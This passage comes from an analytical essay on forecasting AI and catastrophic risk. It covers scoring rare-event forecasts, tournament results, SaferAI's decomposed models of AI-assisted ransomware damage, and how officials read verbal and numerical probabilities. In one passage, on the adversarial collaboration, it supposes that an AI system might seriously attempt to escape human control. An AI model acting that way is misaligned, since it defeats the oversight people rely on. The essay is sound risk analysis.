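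Only about 1,000 to 1,400 of those questions have true probabilities below 1 per cent, and the rest don't help distinguish the forecasters. An organiser who could pick out suitable questions in advance would need only that many. Larger errors are even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1 per cent had been right, the chance of no events would have been 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable".

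Earthquake researchers compare forecasts of rare events by scoring them on the same questions. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates between 2,000 and 20,000 questions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a "yes". It recommends checking, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to tell the forecasts apart. Anyone planning to test forecasters of AI risk could run the same check.

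### Why extinction is still out of reach

Better test design cannot provide an outcome against which to score forecasts of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it does not happen this century, that will not be known until 2100. Even then, that single outcome would barely help distinguish a forecast of 3 per cent from one of 0.38 per cent. An organiser could only test the same forecasters on other rare events, such as earthquakes or bank failures, and their skill might not carry over to extinction, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give about reference classes.

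The test also needs independent questions. An organiser could write 1,000 questions about unlikely AI disasters in different countries and industries, but a single breakthrough in controlling AI might settle most of them at once. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in political forecasting, where the winner of one presidential election affects dozens of other questions. A forecaster who bets everything on the right candidate can therefore appear highly skilled.

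The number of questions needed also grows quickly as the probabilities shrink. An organiser would need about 100,000 questions with true probabilities below 1 in 10,000 to detect a forecaster who never goes below that level. Many disagreements about catastrophe are over numbers that small. titotal describes a survey of AI experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

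Shared questions can show whether a forecaster usually gives unlikely events probabilities that are far too high. If so, a regulator has a reason to distrust that forecaster's 1 per cent estimate for extinction. A forecaster who does well on these questions might still be wrong about AI, because the answers show only that they can give very low probabilities when the evidence calls for them.

### The tournament's first results

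By the time the Forecasting Research Institute reported on near-term accuracy, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on topics including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

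Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Averaged over this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. (Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.)

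The experts were less wrong about AI, but these results give only limited support to their higher estimate of extinction risk. General progress in language models drove the results on all four benchmarks, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Predicting how fast AI improves is also different from predicting whether people will keep control of it. The two are related, and the expert panel expects an AI catastrophe by 2050 to be five times as likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

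The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to trust either the worried or the relaxed forecasters more.

With only 38 questions, though, the institute could easily have missed a real relationship between accuracy and views on risk. Suppose every question is a coin toss, and one forecaster always says 50 per cent while another is always off by ten percentage points. Under the Brier rule, the worse forecaster would still get the better score about 30 per cent of the time over 38 questions and 15 per cent over 100. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates tournaments of 100 questions and finds that they are too short to identify the best forecasters reliably. If luck accounts for much of the accuracy scores, it will weaken any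 correlation with views on risk. The institute calls the evidence limited so far, and more of the questions will resolve in 2030.

### Looking for earlier tests

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that researchers can find out which kinds of forecaster to trust. It calls extending such track records to long-range questions an open problem.

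Even near-term questions can be hard to score. The expert panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. The panel also forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so nobody can be certain until then which figure to compare with the actual losses.

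The result of a good test would change people's minds about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions that would do this and would resolve by 2030. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A single benchmark result is unlikely to be that informative, though a serious attempt by an AI system to escape human control might be.

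### Does rounding throw away information?

Research on foreign policy forecasting contradicts the argument that forecasters might as well use words or wide bands if outcomes cannot show whether 3 per cent is a better estimate than 0.38 per cent. A standard intelligence textbook includes the question of what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) answered it in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

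Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to the categories that various verbal systems can express and measured how much accuracy was lost. Phrases like "we judge" only indicate that something is more likely than not, which leaves two categories. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence give three, and the list of likelihood terms for US intelligence analysts gives seven. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, even though it could have helped by making overconfident people's most extreme forecasts less extreme. The result did not depend on the scoring rule, on short time horizons or on forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent. A broad range of participants could make finer distinctions than the words allow.

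Replacing a correct probability p with m, the midpoint of its category, adds (p − m)² to the expected Brier penalty. If well-calibrated forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, using seven equal categories raises the average penalty by 1 per cent, three by about 6 per cent and two by 12.5 per cent. Real forecasts are not spread evenly, so the actual increases would differ.

This is evidence against describing ordinary political risks only in words, and perhaps against doing so for cybercrime, where forecasters also get regular feedback. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The result does not depend on extreme forecasts, so it mainly shows that people can tell 60 per cent from 70 per cent. The finest scale the study compared was whole percentages, which would round both 1 in 300 and 1 in a billion to zero.

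Researchers could run the same test on small probabilities. Suppose an assessor claims to be able to tell risks of 1 in 1,000 from risks of 1 in 10,000, and half of the questions are of each kind. If the assessor is right, giving separate figures should score better than giving every question the average of the two. Under the logarithmic rule, researchers would need about 19,000 independent questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the better score, and only about ten of the events would happen.

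## Does breaking a risk into steps give a better number?

Cybercrime is a good place to test whether splitting a risk into steps improves the estimate, because criminals attack companies every day and some of the losses are on record, whereas nobody can score a forecast of extinction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI split up nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, asked specialists or language models about each part, and multiplied the answers. The obvious alternative is to ask the specialists just one question, which is how much damage there will be.

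### How SaferAI builds an estimate

The nine scenarios range from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so it is no surprise that AI raises the risk in most of them. For each scenario,

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

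In the scenario that human experts estimated, gangs of about ten experienced criminals break into small and medium-sized firms, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the researchers assume ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4 per cent chance of success, at a cost of about $0.8 million per successful attack:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

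Some of these factors are products or sums. The chance of success is the product of the chances of steps such as getting in, spreading through the network (65 per cent) and encrypting the files (80 per cent). The damage is $650,000 for recovery plus a ransom that averages $165,000 across all victims, because about 30 per cent of them pay about $550,000 each.

As a check, the researchers scaled up their ransom figure to cover all ransomware and got about $600 million a year, against an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The rough match is reassuring, but when factors are multiplied together, an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of another.

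Murray and colleagues then add AI. Nobody has measured how much AI helps at each stage of a real attack, so they use scores on two benchmarks as a stand-in. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts estimate each factor assuming that attackers have an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Some factors are poorly matched to their benchmark. For example, the researchers use Cybench to help estimate how often victims pay, although they admit that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

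Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, along with ranges and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated everything again. SaferAI reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so language models estimated the other eight scenarios.

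SaferAI combines the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, and each run uses a single expert's ranges. Averaging each factor across experts first can give a different result. Suppose one expert expects 40 gangs with a 20 per cent success rate and another expects ten gangs with a 5 per cent rate. At 200 attempts per gang, they predict 1,600 and 100 successful attacks, an average of 850. Averaging the factors first would give 25 gangs with a 12.5 per cent success rate, or only 625.

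### What the experts and the language models estimated

The human panel expected damage to rise with every increase in AI ability. Its simulated results were so skewed that at least three-quarters of them were below the average. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attacks and sums of money than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the figure without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline.

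The language-model panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different security specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the estimates makes such gaps much larger. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage were all 70 per cent lower, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of the human figure. The two panels' actual estimates of the total increase sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

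Here are some of the language models' answers for the ransomware scenario, next to the baseline. Each cell gives the most likely value and, where available, a 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Success in spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
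| Success in encrypting files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Victims who pay | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.53m) |

For every factor in the table, the estimated effect of AI is small compared with the uncertainty.

AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimate for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The language models argued that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

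(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose a quantity's baseline runs from 50 to 600, with 100 most likely and an average of 175. If a language model gives the same most likely value but a range of only 80 to 120, the average drops to 100. If the same thing happened to the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage, the total would fall by 81 per cent, even though the most likely values hadn't changed. The researchers noticed that the language models returned narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios.

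Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran the ransomware scenario with panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. These panels also came close to the human experts on probabilities and differed more on the number of gangs and attempts. The two models were then tested on predicting AI systems' known scores on hacking benchmarks, and were off by only about five percentage points on average. But the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Language models may therefore be better at making best guesses than at estimating how uncertain those guesses are, and SaferAI's totals depend on both.

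### Benchmarks that age quickly

For its October 2025 simulations, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55 per cent on Cybench and a score of 12.5 per cent on BountyBench from a system built on OpenAI's o3. Turning such a score into a level of difficulty takes some improvisation. The o3 system had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

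Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what attackers can use in December 2026. The column for AI that solves both benchmarks may be a closer match. But once a model can solve every task, an even better model can't score higher, so the risk estimate stops rising. SaferAI says it is adding other evidence, such as exercises on simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

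### When one step depends on another

The steps of an attack can be correlated, just as safeguards can fail together. If two steps each succeed against 10 per cent of firms, the attack succeeds against 1 per cent when the steps are independent, and against up to 10 per cent when the same badly defended firms fail at both. With five such steps, the attack succeeds against 0.001 per cent of firms if the steps are independent, but still against 10 per cent if they are completely dependent.

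Partial dependence matters too. If each step works 55 per cent of the time against the weakest tenth of firms and 5 per cent of the time against the rest, each still succeeds 10 per cent of the time overall. The chance that both succeed is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 per cent

or more than three times the figure for independent steps.

Murray and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this mistake by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. If the same firms always fail at both steps, an expert should answer 10 per cent and then 100 per cent, and the product is right. At each later step, experts must picture only the firms that the attacker has already got into, which are weaker than average. An expert who pictures an ordinary firm at every step will give answers that are too low.

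This does not account for links between the chance of success, the number of attempts and the damage. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independent factors and that this is "rarely justified". Modelling the links takes a lot of work, because ten factors form 45 pairs. SaferAI could connect the factors with a statistical function called a copula, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each link is. SaferAI is not sure the result would be better.

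### Fabien Roger's case for asking directly

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who has co-written a paper with SaferAI staff, thinks the links between factors may matter more than the factors themselves. In a published exchange with SaferAI, he suggests showing experts a new AI model, telling them everything known about its abilities and asking them to estimate the likely annual damage. He expects this to give a better estimate of the total than multiplying answers about each step.

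His main reason is that attackers and defenders react. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will launch more of them. If losses grow, firms will spend more on security, and governments or AI companies may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they may be slow to install the fixes. An expert who estimates the total directly can account for all this, whereas multiplying a fixed set of steps may leave out something that changes the answer severalfold.

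In the ransomware example, the damage estimate depends heavily on how gangs and defenders respond to AI. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success and nothing else changes, annual damage rises from $102 million to about $205 million. If the gangs also respond to the higher profits by doubling their attempts, it reaches $410 million. If better defences return the chance of success to its original level and the gangs don't change their behaviour, damage stays at $102 million.

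SaferAI's estimates partly allow for such reactions, since the experts estimated the number of gangs and attempts separately for each level of AI ability. They discussed whether gangs would risk attracting attention with more attacks. They also noted that skill is not the only barrier to becoming a ransomware attacker, since the ransomware group LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. But Murray and colleagues report that the experts found such behaviour hard to take into account. The researchers also held defences constant, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

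Roger also worries that a fixed formula can hide disagreement. Two experts might give the same answer for every factor, so that the formula produces a total of $205 million for both. Asked directly for the total, one might say $100 million because she expects firms to repair their software quickly, and the other might say $1 billion because he expects new gangs to join in. Roger still wants experts to explain their estimates and build models if that helps, and he values better data on individual steps. But he would use those data as evidence for a judgement about the total, rather than accept the formula's result as final.

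### SaferAI's replies

SaferAI first argues that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts in its workshops said so, and a standard textbook cites studies in which people gave better estimates when they worked through the parts of a question. SaferAI accepts that these studies are old and may not apply to its models, and that multiplying the estimates together may lose any accuracy experts gain on each part.

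Experts can still give very different answers to narrow questions. Lorenz and Fritz discuss an earlier SaferAI study in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers could develop malware with an AI's help. The panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. If one panel put each of five steps at 60 per cent and another put each at 43 per cent, multiplying the steps would give overall chances of 7.8 and 1.5 per cent, a fivefold difference.

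SaferAI also argues that experts who give only a total may be imagining different attacks, in which case a difference between their answers would reveal little about whether they disagree on the facts. Specifying each step makes this less likely but does not prevent it. In the rerun by Lorenz and Fritz, the briefing listed both the share of victims who pay (30 per cent) and the average amount they pay ($550,000). The question was about the amount a paying victim hands over, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Anyone who then multiplied by the share who pay would have counted that share twice. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, and after they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median. The same confusion would have been much harder to find inside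 a single estimate of total damage.

SaferAI's strongest argument is that a total alone does not show where the risk comes from. An estimate for each step can help a company decide which defences to improve. Experts could also explain in words what drives their totals, but SaferAI thinks an explicit model makes it clearer where experts disagree. Roger could accept this and still think the total is unreliable.

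### An experiment with ordinary forecasters

Direct evidence on the two methods is scarce. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compared them on three questions about what other people would decide to do. One question, put to 96 people in Spain in April 2019, was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a probability directly. They then estimated May's chance of winning, and how high it would have to be before she would call an election.

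The researchers combined the two answers in four ways and scored the results. The simplest rule, which predicted an election whenever May's chance of winning was above the minimum she would accept, did worse than the direct forecasts. Three gentler rules did better. One of these can never give a probability below 27 per cent or above 73 per cent, so much of its advantage probably came from making confident mistakes less extreme. Such a rule would be useless for rare events. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a constant 50 per cent, and the rules seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best.

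The results were more encouraging when participants answered the original question again after thinking about the parts. About three in ten changed their direct forecasts, and the new forecasts were more accurate by an average of 0.05 on the Brier scale. The study included only three questions and no security experts, so it cannot settle the argument between Roger and SaferAI. But it suggests that a compromise would be to take experts through the steps and then ask them for the total.

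### The comparison that is still missing

To find out which method works better, researchers could give two panels the same information about the latest AI models. One panel would estimate next year's total losses for each of the nine scenarios, and the other would estimate the factors. A year later, the researchers would compare both sets of totals with what happened. SaferAI says it wants to use both methods and adjust its detailed models to the direct estimates, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. It also hasn't yet checked its models against real incidents. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described validation as one of the least developed parts of the field, and no published study appears to have run the comparison since. Lorenz and Fritz compared language models' estimates with those of human panels, but nobody had tested the panels' estimates.

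The test need not be very large. Suppose that direct estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 3 and multiplied ones by a factor of 5, and that researchers score each estimate by its squared error on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on that scale, about 23 results would give a 95 per cent chance that the direct method scores better. Nine scenarios would provide 23 results in under three years. It could take longer in practice, because a single wave of attacks might make several forecasts wrong at once.

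The true losses are harder to establish, because many victims keep attacks secret and published figures conflict. While preparing the baseline, Murray and colleagues found that one security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025 and another put it at $2.73 million in 2024. A fivefold gap like that could decide which method appears more accurate, so the researchers would have to choose their source for losses before seeing any forecasts.

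## How decision-makers respond to numbers and to words

Assessors usually give their estimates to someone else, who has to act on them. Critics of numerical estimates worry that a minister will trust a percentage more than the evidence deserves, while critics of verbal ones worry that a minister will take "unlikely" to mean a different probability from the one the assessor intended. Researchers have tested both worries, but on questions about war and climate change, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

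### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951, a board of senior US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the State Department's head of policy planning asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the State Department had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

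Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed tying five phrases to percentages.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They started with eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. The shorter scale has gaps, such as between 12 and 20 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe lies below its lowest band. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", opposed the whole idea, and one accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision".

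In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

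NATO analysts later gave 23 officers a set of sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The sentences differed only in their words for likelihood, which the officers had to convert into percentages. Most officers gave "better than even" similar percentages, but they disagreed widely about many other phrases. They knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes an earlier survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other phrases.

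### How readers understand "very unlikely"

Climate scientists also define their likelihood terms, and psychologists have tested those definitions on much larger groups. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click a button to see the IPCC's definitions. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range next to each likelihood term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

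| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence included no probability range, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Adding ranges reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent. Letting readers look up the definitions helped less. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, which may have confused some readers, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

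*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Budescu (2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and adding ranges helped. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), tested definitions based on how people already use the words. Readers understood these better than the official ones, but according to Budescu, British and Australian readers' answers still matched the new definitions only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's.

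If people read AI risk reports in the same way, many will greatly overestimate a one in 1,000 risk that a developer calls "very unlikely". But the phrase might also reassure them, because negative phrases such as "unlikely" direct attention to the event not happening (Juanchich, 2020). A reader could therefore overestimate the probability of a catastrophe and still think mainly that there won't be one.

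### Do percentages make readers overconfident?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the fear that percentages make weak evidence look strong. They recruited 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 members of the public. In one set of experiments, participants judged fictional military operations. In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that special forces could "very likely" rescue them if they were there. Others read that these chances were 65 and 80 per cent.

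Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage scenario, those given percentages were less supportive of the raid and more willing to wait for more information than those given words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if percentages created false confidence. On a seven-point scale, average support for the raid was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words. Members of the public were also more cautious when they saw numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, who judged three kinds of operation, the format made no clear difference to support for acting. Participants who saw numbers were slightly more confident in their decisions, but the difference could easily have been chance.

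Some of the extra caution may come from how Friedman and colleagues converted words into numbers. They turned "unlikely" into a 35 per cent chance of harming civilians, but a review they cite found that people usually take the word to mean about 16 per cent. The review's figures for "likely" and "very likely" were 69 and 85 per cent. On those readings, the chance of rescuing the hostages was

verbal version: 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 59 per cent

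numerical version: 0.65 × 0.80 = 52 per cent

The officials who saw numbers may therefore have been judging a worse plan. The researchers reduced this problem by showing participants where each phrase belonged on a seven-step scale, but probably did not remove it.

Both versions also included a warning that the judgements were subjective and the evidence incomplete. The experiment therefore does not show how officials respond to a percentage presented on its own, like the one Evan Hubinger posted about human extinction.

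A trial at the US Defense Intelligence Agency also supports the critics of numbers. In January 1976, the agency began putting percentages in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C showing how far the analyst trusted the sources. It asked 750 readers for their views, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said that these increased their confidence in the information (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). Few liked the letters. That July, the agency extended the percentages to all major judgements in one series of reports and dropped the letters. Readers had become more confident but could no longer use the letters to judge when to be careful. However, only 17 per cent had replied, and their extra confidence may have been justified.

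Decision-makers can also see a percentage and remain unsure. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 per cent, and other analysts put it at 40 per cent, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama ordered the raid despite the uncertainty and later called it "a 55-45 situation".

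None of these decisions was about AI. A minister deciding whether to allow a model's release would have to weigh a much smaller probability against a much larger harm, and people may respond differently to very small probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a few examples of rare events drastically changed people's estimates of extinction risk, and readers of a risk report may be just as easy to sway.

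### Overconfident estimators, and what helps

Friedman and colleagues also had participants make their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven categories and scored both groups with the Brier rule. Officials who used percentages did worse, with average penalties 14 per cent higher, because they gave more extreme answers. Other ways of scoring the phrases reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent, and there was no significant gap among the more accurate half of participants.

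This seems to conflict with Friedman, Baker and colleagues' study of a forecasting tournament, in which rounding forecasts to verbal categories made them less accurate. But the researchers rounded numbers that forecasters had already given, and people who choose a phrase from the start may think differently. Officials answering a quick survey also have less practice than tournament forecasters.

Using words does not cure overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed about 63,000 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries and found similar biases whether they used words or numbers. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. Their average Brier penalty on those statements was

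0.58 × 0.1² + 0.42 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35

whereas answering 50 per cent every time would have cost them only 0.25. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the problem. Careful work may help too, since Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who turned out to be underconfident.

Ranges could help readers notice how uncertain an estimate is. In the 2009 IPCC experiment, participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. For "very likely", the two were typically 23 percentage points apart among people who saw the IPCC's range and 11 points apart among those who saw a narrower one. People therefore pay attention to the width of a range, but Budescu and colleagues did not test whether the width changes their decisions.

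The evidence on written warnings is weaker. Everyone in the hostage experiment saw the same warning, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's readers had little interest in grades for sources. An AI developer that publishes a 2 per cent estimate and adds that the evidence is poor should not count on readers to take that weakness into account.

### Quantification theatre

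Quantification theatre means producing numbers for show when no decision depends on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe something close to this, in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put her p(doom), the chance that AI causes a disaster such as human extinction, at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

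One test is to ask whether the decision would change if the number were ten times higher. If it wouldn't, the next step is to ask how high the number would have to be. A developer might release a model whether the estimated risk was one in a billion or one in 100 million, but refuse at one in 1,000. Its estimate still matters, because a different result could have stopped the release. If no figure would stop it, the estimate is theatre. Decision-makers should answer both questions before they see the number, since it is easy to invent a limit afterwards that the estimate happens to meet. (For probabilities above 10 per cent, they can multiply the odds by ten instead, which turns 60 per cent into about 94 per cent.)

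The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 0.38 per cent. Ten times that is 3.8 per cent, close to the AI experts' median of 3 per cent. A government that had decided to halt frontier AI development if the risk exceeded 1 per cent would halt it at the higher figure but not at the lower one. A government deciding whether to fund any safety research would probably do so at either figure, because even 0.38 per cent of 8 billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. A minister who only quotes the figure in a speech is using it for show rather than to make a decision.

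An estimate can pass this test and still be a bad guide. The first government's policy would depend on the forecasters' estimate not being too low by a factor of three, and Narayanan and Kapoor would consider that reliance much worse than theatre.

Verbal ratings can also be for show. Anthropic's August 2026 rating of "low" for misalignment has no numerical limits, so a risk ten times higher might have received the same rating. Readers also can't tell from the rating what Anthropic would have done if it had been "medium". The published rating therefore fails as a guide to whether a model should be released. Anthropic could fix this without numbers by stating in advance what it will do at each rating, much as developers already do with capability thresholds.

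### When developers assess their own risk

A numerical limit gives developers a reason to keep their estimates low. Suppose that a developer may release a model only if the estimated chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1 per cent, and that its scenario has five steps. If it gives each step a 40 per cent chance, the total is

0.4⁵ ≈ 1.02 per cent

and the developer has to hold the model back. If it gives each step a 25 per cent chance, the total is

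0.25⁵ ≈ 0.098 per cent

and it can go ahead. A reviewer might find either figure reasonable for any one step, but together the changes cut the estimate about tenfold. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. A team that wants to release its model may keep looking for reasons to lower the inputs until the total meets the limit, and then stop looking.

Developers that describe risk in words can change what the words mean. Friedman and colleagues discuss "elastic redefinition", in which analysts reinterpret a vague judgement after the event to avoid criticism. For example, a developer that called an accident "unlikely" could say afterwards that it meant a 30 per cent chance. A developer could also change what a rating covers, as Anthropic did in August, although Anthropic's rating went up.

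Official definitions do not necessarily bind the people in charge. Kent asks who was supposed to tell the director of central intelligence that the revision he had just written was not allowed.

People who want stricter rules also have incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. A regulator that relied on campaigners' estimates could therefore overestimate the risk.

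So far, these arguments are mostly about what people might do. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer lowering the inputs to its risk estimate to meet a numerical limit, and the frameworks that SaferAI graded set no such limit. A regulator could make such adjustments harder by having outsiders approve the inputs before anyone calculates the total. For verbal ratings, it could require developers to publish their definitions in advance and explain any later change.

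Numbers make changes easier to spot. A reviewer who sees that the estimated probability of a step has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent can ask for the evidence. But organisations do not always want outsiders to have that kind of record. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on how accurate their judgements are, arguing that it could expose their analysts to excessive criticism.

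## Absolute estimates and comparisons

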